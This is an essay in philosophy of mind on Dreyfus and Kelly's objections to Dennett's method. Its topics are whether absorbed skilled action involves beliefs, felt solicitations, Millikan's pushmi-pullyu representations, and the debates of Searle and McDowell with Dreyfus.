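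The distinction doesn't show that the runner expressed a belief. People also express pain when they shout "Ouch!", and nobody takes the shout as a claim about the world. But "Getting closer" can be false. If the streetcar was pulling away, the runner was wrong, and he would presumably admit this if someone showed him a film of the chase. His willingness to correct himself would be some evidence that he had a belief, even if he hadn't felt like a believer while he ran.

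Another problem for Dennett is that his catalogue is meant to list beliefs about the subject's experience, but the words he gives the runner are about a streetcar. Someone can believe that a streetcar is getting closer without having beliefs about what it is like to chase it, just as they can believe it is raining without having beliefs about how the rain looks to them.

The experimenter might answer that she told the runner to report his experience, so she has reason to take his words as a report of it. But a runner who follows her instructions has to notice that "I'm straining every muscle" was the wrong sort of remark and stop making it. It is doubtful that anyone could do this while remaining as absorbed as Sartre was. If the runner does remain absorbed, it is more natural to take his gasp to be about the streetcar. Dennett should then record it as a belief about the streetcar, and Dreyfus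 and Kelly would still have to show that it was not one.

### The floor beyond the door

In a second example from Dreyfus and Kelly, a man walks confidently out of a room. An observer might explain this by saying that he wants to leave, and that he believes people leave rooms by the door and the floor continues on the other side. Dreyfus and Kelly think that if someone trained him to report his experience as he left, he would mention neither the door nor the floor. They say he was simply responding to the "to-go-out", the way the situation drew him towards leaving, and conclude that no beliefs need be involved.

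Dreyfus and Kelly support this with a remark of Ludwig Wittgenstein's about following rules. We can imagine a doubt about how to apply a rule, then a second rule that would remove the doubt, and so on. Wittgenstein points out that being able to imagine a doubt does not mean we are in doubt. They say the same about beliefs. The observer can easily imagine the man believing there is a floor beyond the door, but this is no reason to think he does.

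Wittgenstein is right that the observer needs more than her imagination to go on, but this helps Dreyfus and Kelly less than they suppose. The way the man walks gives her evidence that he has no doubts about the floor, since he doesn't slow down, look at the ground or test it with his foot. A dispositionalist would count this same confident stride as part of believing that the floor is there.

Philosophers call a belief occurrent while the person is thinking of it. Otherwise it is a standing belief, like Maria's belief about the milk while she sleeps. On Schwitzgebel's account, to believe that the floor is there is to have certain dispositions. The man would be astonished if he opened the door and found a chasm. He would have stopped if a builder had told him that the floorboards were up. If a visitor in a wheelchair asked whether she could get through, he would say yes without going to look.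 He can have all these dispositions without thinking about the floor.

Dreyfus and Kelly come close to granting this. They say that if someone asked the man to reflect, and made him choose, he might have to conclude that he had believed there was a floor beyond the door and not a chasm. They don't accept his answer as evidence, because the question may have led him to form the belief. They have a point, since a person's quick agreement may show only that they were ready to form a belief. If someone asked the man whether the building contained fewer than 9,000 chairs, he would say yes at once, but it would be odd to insist that he had believed this for years. The floor is different because he was already relying on it, having put his weight on it before anyone asked him.

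Dreyfus and Kelly could say that the man relied on the floor without believing it was there. Someone who climbs a staircase in the dark and reaches for one step too many feels a jolt when her foot comes down, because her legs were ready for another step. This can happen even if she knows how many steps there are. On this view, the man's astonishment at a chasm would be the same kind of jolt, showing that his body was ready for a floor but not that he believed one was there.

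The two cases differ in how widely the person can use the information. Readiness for one more stair affects what the climber does with her legs and little else. She will not tell anyone there is another step or plan on one when she carries a sofa upstairs. What the man takes for granted about the floor also affects what he tells the visitor, how he responds to the builder and which way he would carry the sofa. This wider use is a good reason to call what he takes for granted a belief. The difference also explains why the jolt on the stairs does not make us think the climber had miscounted.

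The example is good evidence that people act without occurrent thoughts about most of what they rely on. It counts against the view that the man must have reasoned about doors and floors before he moved. But Dreyfus and Kelly make the stronger claim that the mind contains no beliefs while a person is coping, and their evidence is what the person would report about the experience. Such reports are poor evidence about standing beliefs, because hardly anyone thinks that people experience their standing beliefs all the time. A representationalist can say that a stored representation of the floor guided the man's steps without his noticing it. His failure to mention such a representation does not show that it was absent, though experiments might. Dennett needs only to show that attributing the belief improves predictions, and it does, because an observer who attributes it will expect the man to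 stop when he hears from the builder.

The charge that interpreters find too many beliefs is partly right. The man would also be astonished if the doorway turned out to be a painting on the wall, the room beyond were full of water or the floor were made of paper. An observer could extend this list indefinitely, and he probably doesn't have a separate mental item for every entry. This is a problem mainly for representationalists, who have to say which of these beliefs he has stored and which he would work out if the question came up. A dispositionalist can say that he is generally ready for an ordinary room, and that the observer may describe this readiness in as many sentences as she wants. Dennett, who thinks language makes beliefs seem more precise than they are, can say much the same. Dreyfus and Kelly are right that the whole list was never in the man's mind, but he may still have had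 a view about the floor.

### The Titchener circles

Dreyfus and Kelly's remaining example comes from experimental psychology. In the Titchener circles, also known as the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than an equal disc surrounded by large ones. When people reach for an object, they open their finger and thumb wider for a larger one before they touch it. Psychologists can measure this opening during the reach to find out whether the illusion affects the grasp as well as the judgment. Dreyfus and Kelly take it that the grasp fits the discs' real sizes, even while the person says that one disc is larger.

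Dreyfus and Kelly use this to give Dennett a choice between two unattractive answers. If he says that the opening of the fingers expresses a belief, then the person believes both that the discs are the same size and that they are different sizes, which is irrational. But the person has only picked up a disc and has not reasoned badly. If Dennett says instead that the grasp expresses nothing, he has to treat speech as the only evidence of how people are directed at things, which Dreyfus and Kelly find too restrictive. They think the hand is directed at the disc without any belief being involved. Merleau-Ponty called this bodily directedness in action "motor intentionality".

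The first answer would be especially awkward for Dennett, whose interpreter starts by assuming rationality, though Mandelbaum could accept it more easily. But Dennett doesn't have to give either answer. His method admits button presses as well as speech, but only those with an agreed meaning, and nobody has agreed on a meaning for opening the fingers. Dennett also accepts that many brain events pick out some feature of the world and adjust behaviour without the person becoming aware of them. He could count whatever controls the grip among these and attribute to the person only the belief that the discs differ.

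Dispositionalists have good reason to agree. If someone offers the person money for choosing the larger disc, they will choose the one that looks larger, and they will be surprised when a ruler shows that the two are equal. Almost everything they would say, choose and infer fits the belief that the discs differ in size, and only the grip fits the belief that they are the same. A single response isolated from all the others is not enough for a second belief, for the same reason that readiness for a missing stair is not. If the illusion really does not affect the grip, Dreyfus and Kelly have found something that guides an action without being a belief, but Dennett can agree with them.

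Experiments are needed to find out whether the illusion affects the grip. Psychologists expected that it would not, because of a theory that people have two visual systems. *Use of remote data collection methodology to test for an illusory effect* explains that the ventral stream processes how an object looks, while the dorsal stream guides movements towards it. If the two are separate, the rings of circles should affect people's judgments but have little effect on their movements.

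Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues made the first comparison of this illusion's effects on judgment and on grasping, and other researchers often cite it as evidence that grasping is immune. *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* points out that, in their data, the illusion changed the opening of the hand by about 65 per cent as much as it changed people's judgments. The difference may come from the experiment's design. People making judgments compared two discs in contrasting rings, so that one looked too large and the other too small, but people grasping reached for only one disc, in one ring. When later researchers used a different judgment task, the effect on judgment fell to about the size of the effect on grip.

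*Modal and amodal cognition*, a review of several areas of psychology, also finds good evidence that the illusion affects grasping about as much as it affects perception. It cites earlier work by Franz and Gegenfurtner and a multi-laboratory replication by Kopiske and colleagues.

Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, maintaining that the illusion has only a minimal effect on how wide the hand opens. They tested a rival explanation, that the effect is small because people about to grasp a disc look straight at it and ignore the ring. After tracking hand and eye movements, they rejected this explanation and attributed the difference between judgment and grasp to the different problems the brain has to solve in seeing an object and in grasping it. Their result bears on why such a difference would occur, but other experiments still provide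 evidence that this illusion mostly affects judgment and grasp alike.

Other illusions provide better evidence that perception and action are separate. In the first experiment of *A double dissociation between action and perception in bimanual grasping*, an illusion made the longer of two objects look shorter than the other. Fourteen people reached for the objects with both hands. Their hands opened to an average of 260 millimetres for the longer object and 253 for the shorter one, in line with the real lengths. Another 13 people showed with their hands how long each object looked, and they got the order wrong, averaging 205 millimetres for the longer object and 215 for the shorter. Because different people did the two tasks, the experiment doesn't show that any one person grasped one way and judged the other. But a weaker effect of the illusion on grasping can't explain the result, because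 the two averages differ in opposite directions.

In *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture*, Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation of why the illusions differ. They used a modified version of the diagonal illusion, which changed people's judgments of size by about 10 per cent but had no effect on their grasp, whether the objects were small or large. They suggest that people grasp an object by moving each finger to a position on it, without using its apparent size. Most size illusions don't change the apparent positions, so the grasp is accurate. The Ebbinghaus figure also shifts the apparent positions, which makes the grasp inaccurate.

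Dreyfus and Kelly therefore chose an unfortunate example. If the Titchener circles affect the hand about as much as the eye, an observer who infers a belief from the grip will infer the same mistaken belief that the person states aloud, and there is no contradiction to explain away. They could restate the argument with one of the other illusions. But if Smeets and colleagues are right, size does not guide the fingers, so the grip is no evidence of how big the person takes the object to be. The person misjudges the object's size but correctly locates the places to hold it. That removes the supposed irrationality, as Dreyfus and Kelly wanted, and they can still say that the fingers are directed at those places without any belief about them. But that claim would be only about the fingers, and the person reaching out may well believe that there is a disc on the table, that it is light enough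 to lift and that the experimenter wants it picked up.

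## Why a felt demand to act may not be a belief

Even if the runner believes he is getting closer to the streetcar, and the man leaving the room believes there is a floor beyond the door, a list of their beliefs could still leave something out. In the second half of their paper, Dreyfus and Kelly argue that people often feel drawn to act by what is around them, and that an interpreter who records only beliefs will miss this.

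Levine's objection to Dennett concerned qualia, felt qualities of experience that are not about anything. Dreyfus and Kelly largely side with Dennett on qualia, and accept that nobody has such an experience without believing they are having it. They are concerned instead with states directed at things in the world. If they are right, Dennett has missed some of the intentionality he set out to describe.

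### Stepping back from a painting

A visitor is walking along the wall of a museum when an enormous picture just to her right catches her attention. At first its size overwhelms her, but she soon feels pushed to step away from the wall. She backs away without deciding to, and her tension falls as the picture comes into view. She stops when the distance feels right.

Dreyfus and Kelly take their explanation from Merleau-Ponty, who thought that every object, like every picture in a gallery, has a best distance and direction for viewing it. People experience their distance from an object as a tension that rises and falls around this norm, rather than as a length. Someone who backs away too far will feel drawn forward. Phenomenologists say a person in the best position has an optimal grip on the object, which *Levels and Norm-Development* explains as finding the bodily position from which it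 appears most clearly.

The norm is only a standard for seeing the picture well, not a moral one, since nobody does wrong by standing too close. But Dreyfus and Kelly think the visitor feels she is in the wrong place, which would make the norm more than a set point like a thermostat's.

They borrow the word "solicit" from the Gestalt psychologists. When they say that the picture solicits her to step back, they mean that she immediately feels drawn to do so, without any act of will. Watzl (2014), in *Perceptual Guidance*, points out that a philosopher can accept that people have such experiences without accepting the strange idea that pictures make requests, which the word may suggest.

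Dreyfus and Kelly also call what the visitor senses an "affordance". The psychologist James Gibson coined this term for the possibilities for action that an environment offers an animal. In Gibson's sense, food affords nourishment even to someone who has just eaten and feels no attraction to it, whereas Dreyfus and Kelly use the term only when someone feels the attraction. Elsewhere, as Watzl notes, Dreyfus separates affordances from solicitations, such as the attraction of an apple when he is hungry. This distinction is clearer, because an apple can feed people whether or not they feel like eating it. The psychologist Kurt Lewin had earlier called such an attraction a "demand character". According to *Designing Smart Objects to Support Affording Situations*, he thought it depended on the person's motivation as well as on the surroundings.

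### Belief without the pull

The argument that the visitor's experience is not a belief runs as follows:

1. Feeling drawn back is essential to the visitor's experience of the picture.
2. She could believe that she was too close to the picture without feeling drawn back.
3. She could even believe that the picture was soliciting her to step back without feeling drawn back.
4. If her experience were one of these beliefs, she could not have that belief without feeling drawn back.
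5. So her experience is neither of these beliefs.

Dreyfus and Kelly add that Dennett's method treats every conscious experience that is about something as a belief, and they conclude that it is bound to miss the felt demand to act.

A person can believe that they are too close to a picture and feel no pull to step back. A guard posted a metre from it may know that nobody can see it properly from there and still be content to stay. People can also know what a thing is good for long before they feel any solicitation from it. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, describe a girl who can't yet ride a bicycle. She knows that bicycles are for riding because she has seen others ride them, but she has to learn how before she feels the bicycle drawing the right movements from her.

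A stranger case is someone who believes that the picture is soliciting her but feels nothing. If being solicited means feeling drawn, her belief is false. But she might still hold it, for instance after reading that the picture makes everyone recoil, and the argument requires only that she could.

Dreyfus and Kelly also say that the felt demand is not a belief because beliefs are about how the world is, while the visitor senses where she ought to be. This adds little, since people also have beliefs about what they ought to do. Their main argument applies to these beliefs too, because the visitor could believe that she ought to step back and still feel no pull. Watzl makes the same point about someone who judges that she should dance to a piece of music but has no inclination to. Some moral philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being moved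 at all, but this is hard to accept for a judgment about where to stand in a museum.

The visitor could believe that she was too close without feeling a pull, but this shows only that having an ordinary belief of this sort is not enough for having the experience. Her experience might still be a special kind of belief that includes a pull, just as a poodle is a kind of dog even though a person can own a dog without owning a poodle. To rule this out, Dreyfus and Kelly need to identify some way in which the pull behaves differently from a belief.

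Watzl discusses an example of Tamar Gendler's in which someone steps onto a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon. She has every reason to trust it and believes it is perfectly safe, but still feels an urge to back away. If this urge were a belief that the glass was dangerous, she would believe it was both dangerous and safe. Dreyfus and Kelly tried to show something similar with the Titchener circles, but the walkway is a better example because the urge clearly conflicts with what she believes. Mandelbaum could accept this contradiction too. Gendler says instead that the urge comes from an "alief", an automatic and usually emotional state that does not change when the person's beliefs do.

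### Whether the pull survives attention

None of this yet shows that Dennett's method misses anything. A catalogue of beliefs about an experience does not have to contain the experience, just as a doctor's note about a headache does not have to contain the pain. The experimenter could write that the visitor believes she felt pushed away from the picture. Dreyfus and Kelly argue that this is not enough, because people feel solicitations only when they are not looking for them. Someone who tries to work out how far to stand from the person she is talking to loses the sense of the right distance. Someone who watches her own hand as it prepares to grip something changes how it responds. They conclude that the visitor cannot believe what her experience conveys while she is having it, because the tension disappears as soon as she reflects on it.

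Their examples show that people can spoil a practised activity by thinking about how to do it. Similarly, Kiverstein and Rietveld say that the girl on the bicycle would soon lose control if she thought about each small adjustment of her body. But noticing a pull is different from working out how to respond to it. In one of Watzl's examples, someone who isn't hungry, and who ate too much cake the night before, finds a piece of chocolate cake appealing every time she sees it. She can hardly resist it without noticing that she wants it, and noticing doesn't make the attraction go away. Watzl compares itches to solicitations because an itch seems like a command to scratch. Noticing an itch doesn't make it go away either, and thinking about it usually makes it worse.

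Even if the visitor loses the feeling when she attends to it, she can say a moment later that the picture was pushing her back. Dreyfus and Kelly must rely on memories like this themselves, or they could not have described the experience in such detail. Reflection may still distort what people remember, and Jackson (2015), in *Does Perception Have Content?*, complains that philosophers who study perception pay too little attention to this danger. But it affects the phenomenologist's description as much as the experimenter's catalogue, so it is a reason to treat both with care. It doesn't show that the catalogue must leave out the pull.

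Dreyfus and Kelly therefore have a stronger case against the view that every such experience is a belief than against Dennett's way of collecting data. They still have to show that what happened in the gallery can't be explained by something more familiar than a solicitation.

### A belief together with a desire

The most obvious alternative is that the visitor believes she is too close to see the picture properly and wants to see it. This explains why the guard stays where he is, since he shares her belief but not her desire. It also fits Dreyfus and Kelly's own description, in which the viewer feels drawn to a distance "given his perceptual needs and desires". Dings likewise argues in *Understanding phenomenological differences in how affordances solicit action* that an affordance solicits someone only if it is relevant to their concerns. Even what captures people's attention against their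 will can depend on what they are trying to do. Watzl gives the example of a red circle that captures a person's attention while she is responding to colours, but not while she is responding to shapes.

Someone who gives this explanation agrees that belief is not enough, and Dennett can agree too. His catalogue lists only beliefs, but taking the intentional stance has always meant attributing desires as well. An interpreter who predicts that the visitor will step back because she wants to see the picture has taken her motive into account.

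But a person can have the belief and the desire without feeling any pull. Suppose another visitor reads on a label that the picture looks best from five metres away. She wants to see it at its best, so she walks back, counting her steps. She acts on a belief and a desire, but she has to work out where to go, and she does not feel the picture pushing her there.

A defender could reply that the desire has to be a felt urge. The person looking at the cake would then have two experiences at once, seeing a brown triangular object and feeling an urge to eat it. Similarly, someone who recoils from sour milk might smell it and separately feel disgust. Watzl objects that a smoker's craving does not seem to come from anything in front of her, whereas the cake would have looked different if it had been less appealing. This is not decisive, because an urge might change how the cake looks without being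 part of seeing it. A better example for him is an explosion outside the window that seizes the attention of someone trying to work. She feels drawn to listen, and it is hard to separate this from hearing the noise.

### One state that describes and directs

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) argues that a single representation can do the jobs of both the shopper's list and the detective's. The name comes from a *Doctor Dolittle* animal with a head at each end.

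When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to it. The call describes where food is, because it works properly only if there is food where she is. It also directs the chicks to come and eat. These two contents are different, so the call can go wrong in two ways. The hen may call where there is no food, or the chicks may not come.

Millikan explains these contents by what the call is for. On her theory, the function of a kind of thing is roughly whatever its earlier examples did that explains why the kind has persisted. Something can have a function even if it often fails to perform it. Most of the blinks people make when an object comes too close to the eye are useless, but the reflex survives because it sometimes keeps something out. Similarly, hens still make the food call because it has brought chicks to food often enough.

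On this theory, the call is not a description and an instruction joined together. An ordinary belief leads to action only in combination with desires and other beliefs, but the call presumably moves the chicks directly. They do not first form the belief that there is food nearby and then combine it with their desire to eat. If the hen calls from somewhere else, they go there instead.

Millikan suggests that people perceive affordances in a similar way. A person's perception of a room represents its layout and also guides her movements, so a difference in the layout leads directly to a difference in how she moves. On this view, a single state represents the picture in the gallery as very close and directs the visitor to move back. She doesn't have to decide to move, because the state already includes that instruction. The guard's belief about the distance includes no instruction, so he can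 have it without feeling any urge to move back.

This explanation fits the gallery example better than one based on a belief and a desire, because it accounts for the difference between the visitor who backs away and the one who counts her steps. Philosophers have often overlooked it because they think mainly of states that describe the world. Ward (2026) points out that neuroscientists and psychologists also regularly attribute states such as motor commands to the brain.

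In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if we accept both these two-way states and the kind of theory Millikan uses to explain content, every representation turns out to be a two-way state. The guard's belief would then include an instruction too, and the explanation of why he feels no pull would fail. But a philosopher could keep the two-way states and look for another theory of content. The main reason to believe in such states is that animals adjust what they do to their surroundings without drawing inferences, and this does not depend on how their states get their contents.

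The theory also doesn't explain why the visitor feels pushed. It gives her state the function of moving her back, but a state could control a movement without the person feeling anything. Watzl thinks this may happen when unconscious visual processes guide a hand to a hammer.

### Seeing what is to be done

Perhaps the visitor sees that the picture is something to step back from, much as she sees that it is large. Siegel (2014), in *Affordances and the Contents of Perception*, calls such experiences "experienced mandates". *Conscious Action/Zombie Action* quotes an example in which a tuft of hair keeps falling over someone's eye during an important conversation, and the other person sees it as something that should be moved away. Many philosophers have used affordances as evidence that perception does not represent the world. According to Jackson, Siegel replies that nothing about affordances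 prevents perception from representing them.

Such a perception would represent the world without being a belief. People who have measured the two discs in the Titchener illusion no longer believe one is larger, but it still looks larger. Likewise, the visitor could perceive the picture as something to step back from, whatever she believed about it.

However, Dreyfus and Kelly's argument seems to work against this perception as well as belief. Mitchell (2021), in *Experiencing Mandates*, imagines someone recovering from food poisoning who sees rows of chocolate bars in a supermarket. They look inviting, but he is unmoved. If that is possible, the visitor could see the picture as something to step back from without feeling any pull. Dreyfus and Kelly would deny that the chocolate solicits him, because in their sense a solicitation must be felt as a pull.

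Mitchell reports that Siegel tries to close this gap by adding to what the experience represents. When music moves someone to dance, her experience represents the music as something to dance to, and also represents this demand as "answered". Mitchell replies with the example of a football spectator who watches a player run towards the ball in front of an open goal. She sees the ball as something for the player to kick. Her experience could represent the demand as answered, but she feels no pull to kick anything. Adding that the demand is answered "by me" doesn't help much, because infants and animals probably feel drawn to things without being able to represent themselves in this way. It is also unclear how a chocolate éclair could *look* answered by someone.

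Mitchell concludes that the pull is a feeling of bodily readiness, separate from how the object looks. The picture looks like something to step back from, and the visitor also feels her body getting ready to step. Resisting is uncomfortable because she has to hold back a movement her body is already preparing. This also explains why the pull is missing in the supermarket, where the chocolate looks inviting but the man's body does not prepare to reach for it. Mitchell leaves open whether the feeling of readiness is a further representation, of the body, or not a representation at all.

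This seems the most promising account of what the visitor feels, and it can be combined with Millikan's. A state that directs the visitor to step back would naturally prepare her muscles for the step, and she could feel them preparing.

### Not a belief, or not a representation

On all these alternatives, a belief about the picture is not enough to explain the visitor's experience. To that extent Dreyfus and Kelly are right, and a list of only a person's beliefs omits some of their states that are directed at the world. But the alternatives still involve representations. Millikan's two-way states are representations, and so are perceptions of what is to be done. Representationalists would say the same of the visitor's belief and desire.

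The visitor's experience could therefore be a representation even if it is not a belief. Maria's desire for white coffee, for example, is not a belief, but it has a content, which is that she gets white coffee. Dreyfus and Kelly say in their paper that the visitor's experience also has a content of its own, which she experiences as a solicitation.

Kiverstein and Rietveld do make the stronger claim that a skilled person can be directed at her surroundings without representing them. They say the standard she follows is how good a grip she has on the situation, rather than whether anything is true. On their account, the girl who has learned to ride has no goal in mind as she steers, and she feels that the road and the bicycle are drawing her movements from her. This may accurately describe how riding feels, but the hen's chicks presumably have no goal in mind either, and if Millikan is right,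 a representation brings them to the food. To know whether the girl's steering also depends on representations, we would need to know what guides her movements as well as how they feel to her.

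## Whether skilled action is represented or conceptual after all

A cyclist's experience of riding cannot settle whether representations guide her. John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague at Berkeley, made this kind of objection to him for years. He thought every intentional action involves a representation of what would count as success, whether or not the agent notices it. John McDowell objected instead that catching a ball or opening a door already draws on the capacities people use in judging and reasoning. Either could be right even if skilled action involves no beliefs, because an intention is not a belief, and someone may use a concept without forming a belief.

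### Searle's intention in action

In *The Phenomenological Illusion*, Searle (2005) takes his method from Bertrand Russell's analysis of "The king of France is bald". Russell asked what would have to be the case for this sentence to be true, not what it feels like to say it. Searle analyses mental states in the same way, by their conditions of satisfaction. He counts anything with such conditions as a representation, even if it is not a picture or a sentence in the head.

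Suppose a man gets up and walks to the door. If he decided to do so beforehand, he had what Searle calls a prior intention. Even if he didn't, he has an "intention in action" while he walks. He carries out this intention only if it causes his body to move. If someone else worked his legs by remote control, he would reach the door without carrying out his intention.

In *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, Gehrman and Schwenkler describe two cases that Searle used to separate the intention from the movement. In one, a man with an anaesthetised arm tries to raise it with his eyes closed while someone holds it down. It seems to him that his arm is going up, but it stays where it is. In the other, a surgeon stimulates a patient's motor cortex and the arm rises, but the patient does not experience raising it. Searle thinks that an ordinary action includes both the intention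 and the movement, and that the intention causes the movement.

Searle thought that people rely on some capacities they do not represent. He called these capacities the Background and held that mental states can be about things only because people have them (Masís, 2020). A skier, for example, can intend to make a better turn without also intending each shift of weight that keeps her upright. The idea appealed to Dreyfus because it resembled his own account of coping, but he wanted to take it much further. Searle thought the skier's balance serves her intention to turn, whereas Dreyfus thought she may need no such intention when she is skiing at her best.

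### Tennis and basketball

Dreyfus (2002) begins his case in *Intelligence without representation* with how people acquire skills, using the example of a learner driver. At first she changes into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour, and later she also listens to the engine. Once she is competent, if she leaves a motorway too fast, she considers her speed and the state of the road and decides whether to brake. With more practice she sees at once that she is going too fast, but she still has to decide what to do. When she is an expert, her foot comes off the accelerator without her having to decide. Dreyfus thinks that by this stage she has replaced her rules with an ability to tell a great many situations apart and respond to each in its own way.

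Dreyfus says something similar about a tennis swing. A beginner tries to keep the racket perpendicular to the court. An expert who is playing well feels his arm going up and moving to the right place, but could not say what angle the racket makes. He senses only whether he is getting closer to the best position or further from it. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Skillful Coping*, Dreyfus thought that such "conditions of improvement" guide skilled action, rather than goals people represent to themselves.

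Searle claimed that people who act intentionally experience themselves as causing their movements. Dreyfus objected that people roll over in bed, brush their teeth, or drum their fingers during a dull lecture with no such experience. A tennis player, he said, feels that the ball, the court and his running opponent are drawing the stroke out of him. Searle replied that someone who does not experience his intention as the cause of a movement must experience the movement passively, like a patient whose hand moves because a surgeon is stimulating his brain. Dreyfus thought that the player lets the situation move him, but that the stroke is still his because he could stop if he wanted to.

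This is a good objection to Searle's claim about experience, but it provides little evidence about what causes the stroke. The ball can affect the player's arm only through his eyes and brain, so the situation may cause the stroke by first producing a state in him that directs it. He would feel the pull of the ball whether or not such a state directed his stroke.

Dreyfus also attacked Searle's claim that conscious people always know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. He liked to quote the basketball player Larry Bird, who said he had often passed the ball and "not realized I've passed it until a moment or so later". Bird's remark counts against the claim as Searle first stated it, but it does not show that Bird had no intention to pass. Searle himself later said that people in a lift move to a comfortable distance from one another intentionally, without planning to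 and perhaps without being aware of it. If he is right, someone can have an intention in action and still be surprised to learn what he has just done. Bird's surprise was also limited, since he presumably knew all along that he was playing basketball and trying to help his team score.

### Whether experience can settle the matter

Searle accuses Dreyfus of the "phenomenological illusion", the mistake of thinking that if a feature of the mind does not show up in experience, it is not there. He illustrates this with Paul Grice's argument about seeing. A woman is looking at a vase when someone slips a mirror in front of it, and she now sees the reflection of another vase exactly like the first. Her experience does not change, but she no longer sees the first vase, because it no longer causes her experience. So seeing something depends on a condition that a person may not be able to feel, and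 Searle thinks the same is true of acting intentionally.

Searle has an answer to the claim that the tennis player has only conditions of improvement. A player trying to improve a stroke can succeed or fail, so conditions of improvement are one kind of conditions of satisfaction. By Searle's definition, anything that has conditions of satisfaction is a representation. This holds even if the player doesn't know in advance what a perfect swing would feel like.

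Dreyfus had already conceded most of this. He wrote that Searle's logical condition is not in dispute if it is stated minimally enough, and that an action can conform to conditions of satisfaction without the agent having them in mind. To this extent, they disagree only about the word "representation". But Searle also needs a separate state that causes the swing, and his definition doesn't establish one. If anything that can succeed or fail is a representation, then the swing itself is a representation, whether or not a separate state causes it.

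Searle would say that the player acts intentionally, which is enough to show that there is such a state. He compares a man who walks to the door without thinking with one who concentrates on every step. The two walks feel different, but Searle holds that each man succeeds only if his intention moved his body. That seems right about the man who concentrates, but for the man who walks without thinking it assumes that there was such an intention, which Dreyfus doubts. Other philosophers, including Anscombe (as Gehrman and Schwenkler point out), have accepted that such a walk is intentional without agreeing that an inner state must have caused it.

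Dreyfus has to explain how the player reaches the right position if nothing in him represents it. He borrows Merleau-Ponty's comparison with a soap bubble, which becomes a sphere because each bit of soap responds to the forces next to it. The final shape plays no part in this, so the comparison shows that a process can reliably reach a result without representing it. But hitting the ball into the net is a mistake in a way that a bubble's bursting or coming out lopsided is not. Dreyfus agrees that coping can succeed or fail, so he needs more than this comparison to explain how.

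### Kelly's proposal

Sean Kelly, who studied with both Dreyfus and Searle, tried to reconcile their views in *Closing the Gap* (2005). He argues that two of Searle's claims conflict. Searle says that nothing can be part of a mental state's content unless the person could in principle become conscious of it. He also says that the causal conditions on seeing and acting are part of their content, although describing experience does not reveal them.

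Kelly can find no difference between seeing a truck and seeing that the truck is causing one's experience of it. Searle answered by comparing seeing with imagining. Someone with a superb visual imagination might picture a yellow Volkswagen in as much detail as if it were in front of her, but she would feel that she was producing the image herself. Kelly replies that the contrast shows at most that people do not feel they cause what they see, not that they feel the car causing it.

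Kelly therefore proposes to move the causal condition out of the content. The truck must cause the experience for it to count as seeing rather than hallucinating, but the experience represents only the truck, not the fact that the truck caused it. Kelly develops this proposal for perception, but it can be extended to action. A stroke might count as the player's own action only if his intention caused it, even though he has no thought or feeling about causes while he plays. Dreyfus could then be right about the experience and Searle about the condition, but they would still disagree about whether the absorbed player has an intention for the condition to apply to.

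Kelly also thinks that both his teachers overlooked what matters most about coping. When someone deep in conversation reaches for a doorknob, the knob draws her hand into a certain shape, and that shape feels right, so her activity is subject to a norm. But Kelly denies that the activity has a direction of fit, because direction of fit matters only where two things can fail to match. A smoker can tell himself "Don't smoke!" and light a cigarette anyway, but in Kelly's view nobody can be drawn to grip a doorknob in one way while absorbed and grip it in another. She would have to notice the pull to resist it, and noticing it would make it disappear.

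An action can still fail on this view. Someone may walk confidently towards a door painted on a wall and bump his nose, even though his body did what the situation called for. Kelly's treatment of a typist who means to type "food" but types "good" is harder to accept. She says afterwards that she intended to type an *f*, but Kelly thinks she is reading this intention back into a moment when she had none. He compares philosophers who believe her to a child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on every time he looks.

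The comparison is a fair warning, but it does not support Kelly's view. A child who concluded that the light goes off when the door closes would also be guessing, unless he found the switch. Similarly, we cannot tell from the typist's experience whether she had the intention.

Kelly's claim that pull and action always match also makes typing errors hard to explain. If an absorbed typist always does what the situation draws her to do, then when she types a *g* instead of an *f*, the situation drew her to type the *g*, and it is hard to see what she got wrong. Kelly can say that the result was wrong because the word on the screen differs from the word in the text she is copying, but then the text sets the standard and the pull adds nothing to it. It would be simpler to admit that the situation called for an *f* and her finger missed. He has little reason to resist this, since someone can notice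 the pull of a chocolate cake and leave the cake uneaten while still feeling the pull. The pull then has something like the direction of fit of an instruction, as Millikan's account of such states would lead us to expect.

### McDowell and the "myth of the mental"

McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994) is mainly about how experience can give people reasons for what they think. He argues that the capacities they use in thinking are already at work in what they see and hear. He calls a capacity conceptual only if a person can also use it in active thought, including thought about whether her reasons are any good. She need not have a word for everything she sees. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, someone who sees a shade of colour she cannot name can remember it and reason about it later, which is enough for McDowell to count the capacity as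 conceptual.

McDowell thinks the same of action. A woman who leaps for a frisbee does not stop to think, but if asked what she was doing, she can say she was catching it. In his view, she can answer so easily because she already understood that she was catching it, so what she was doing was conceptual before she put it into words.

In a 2005 lecture, Dreyfus accused McDowell of believing in a "myth of the mental". He thought McDowell was saying that skilled people apply general concepts to their situation, and that they do so from a detached point of view. McDowell answered that he believed neither. He said that concepts can be specific to a situation, as when a carpenter notices that a hammer is too heavy for this job, and that the mind need not be detached from what the body is doing. He suggested that the real myth was Dreyfus's own picture of the mind as detached. In *Response to McDowell*,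 Dreyfus (2007) admitted that he had misread McDowell on both points.

Dreyfus continued to disagree with McDowell, who extended Kant's claim about the "I think" to action by saying there must always be an "I do". Dreyfus thought there is no "I" in the best performances, just as there was none in Sartre's chase after the streetcar. He noted that Homer could be translated as saying that the heroes' arms "shot out" to the food. On his account, people at their best need no self-awareness, only the ability to start paying attention if the brain signals that something is going wrong.

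Dreyfus also thought that McDowell misunderstood what capacities are. People exercise a capacity only on some occasions, so he saw no sense in saying that one is "operative" in everything they do. But a capacity can affect what someone does even when she is not deliberately using it. Someone who can read does not have to decide to read the word "EXIT" over a door. She cannot help seeing a word, and she might head for the door without giving it a thought.

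But McDowell still has to show that all skilled action uses conceptual capacities, and the woman's answer about the frisbee is weak evidence for this. She may have been ready to describe the catch without having used the concept in making it, just as people can be ready to form a belief they do not yet have. Larry Bird recognised his passes as passes only after he had made them.

### What experts can do without thinking

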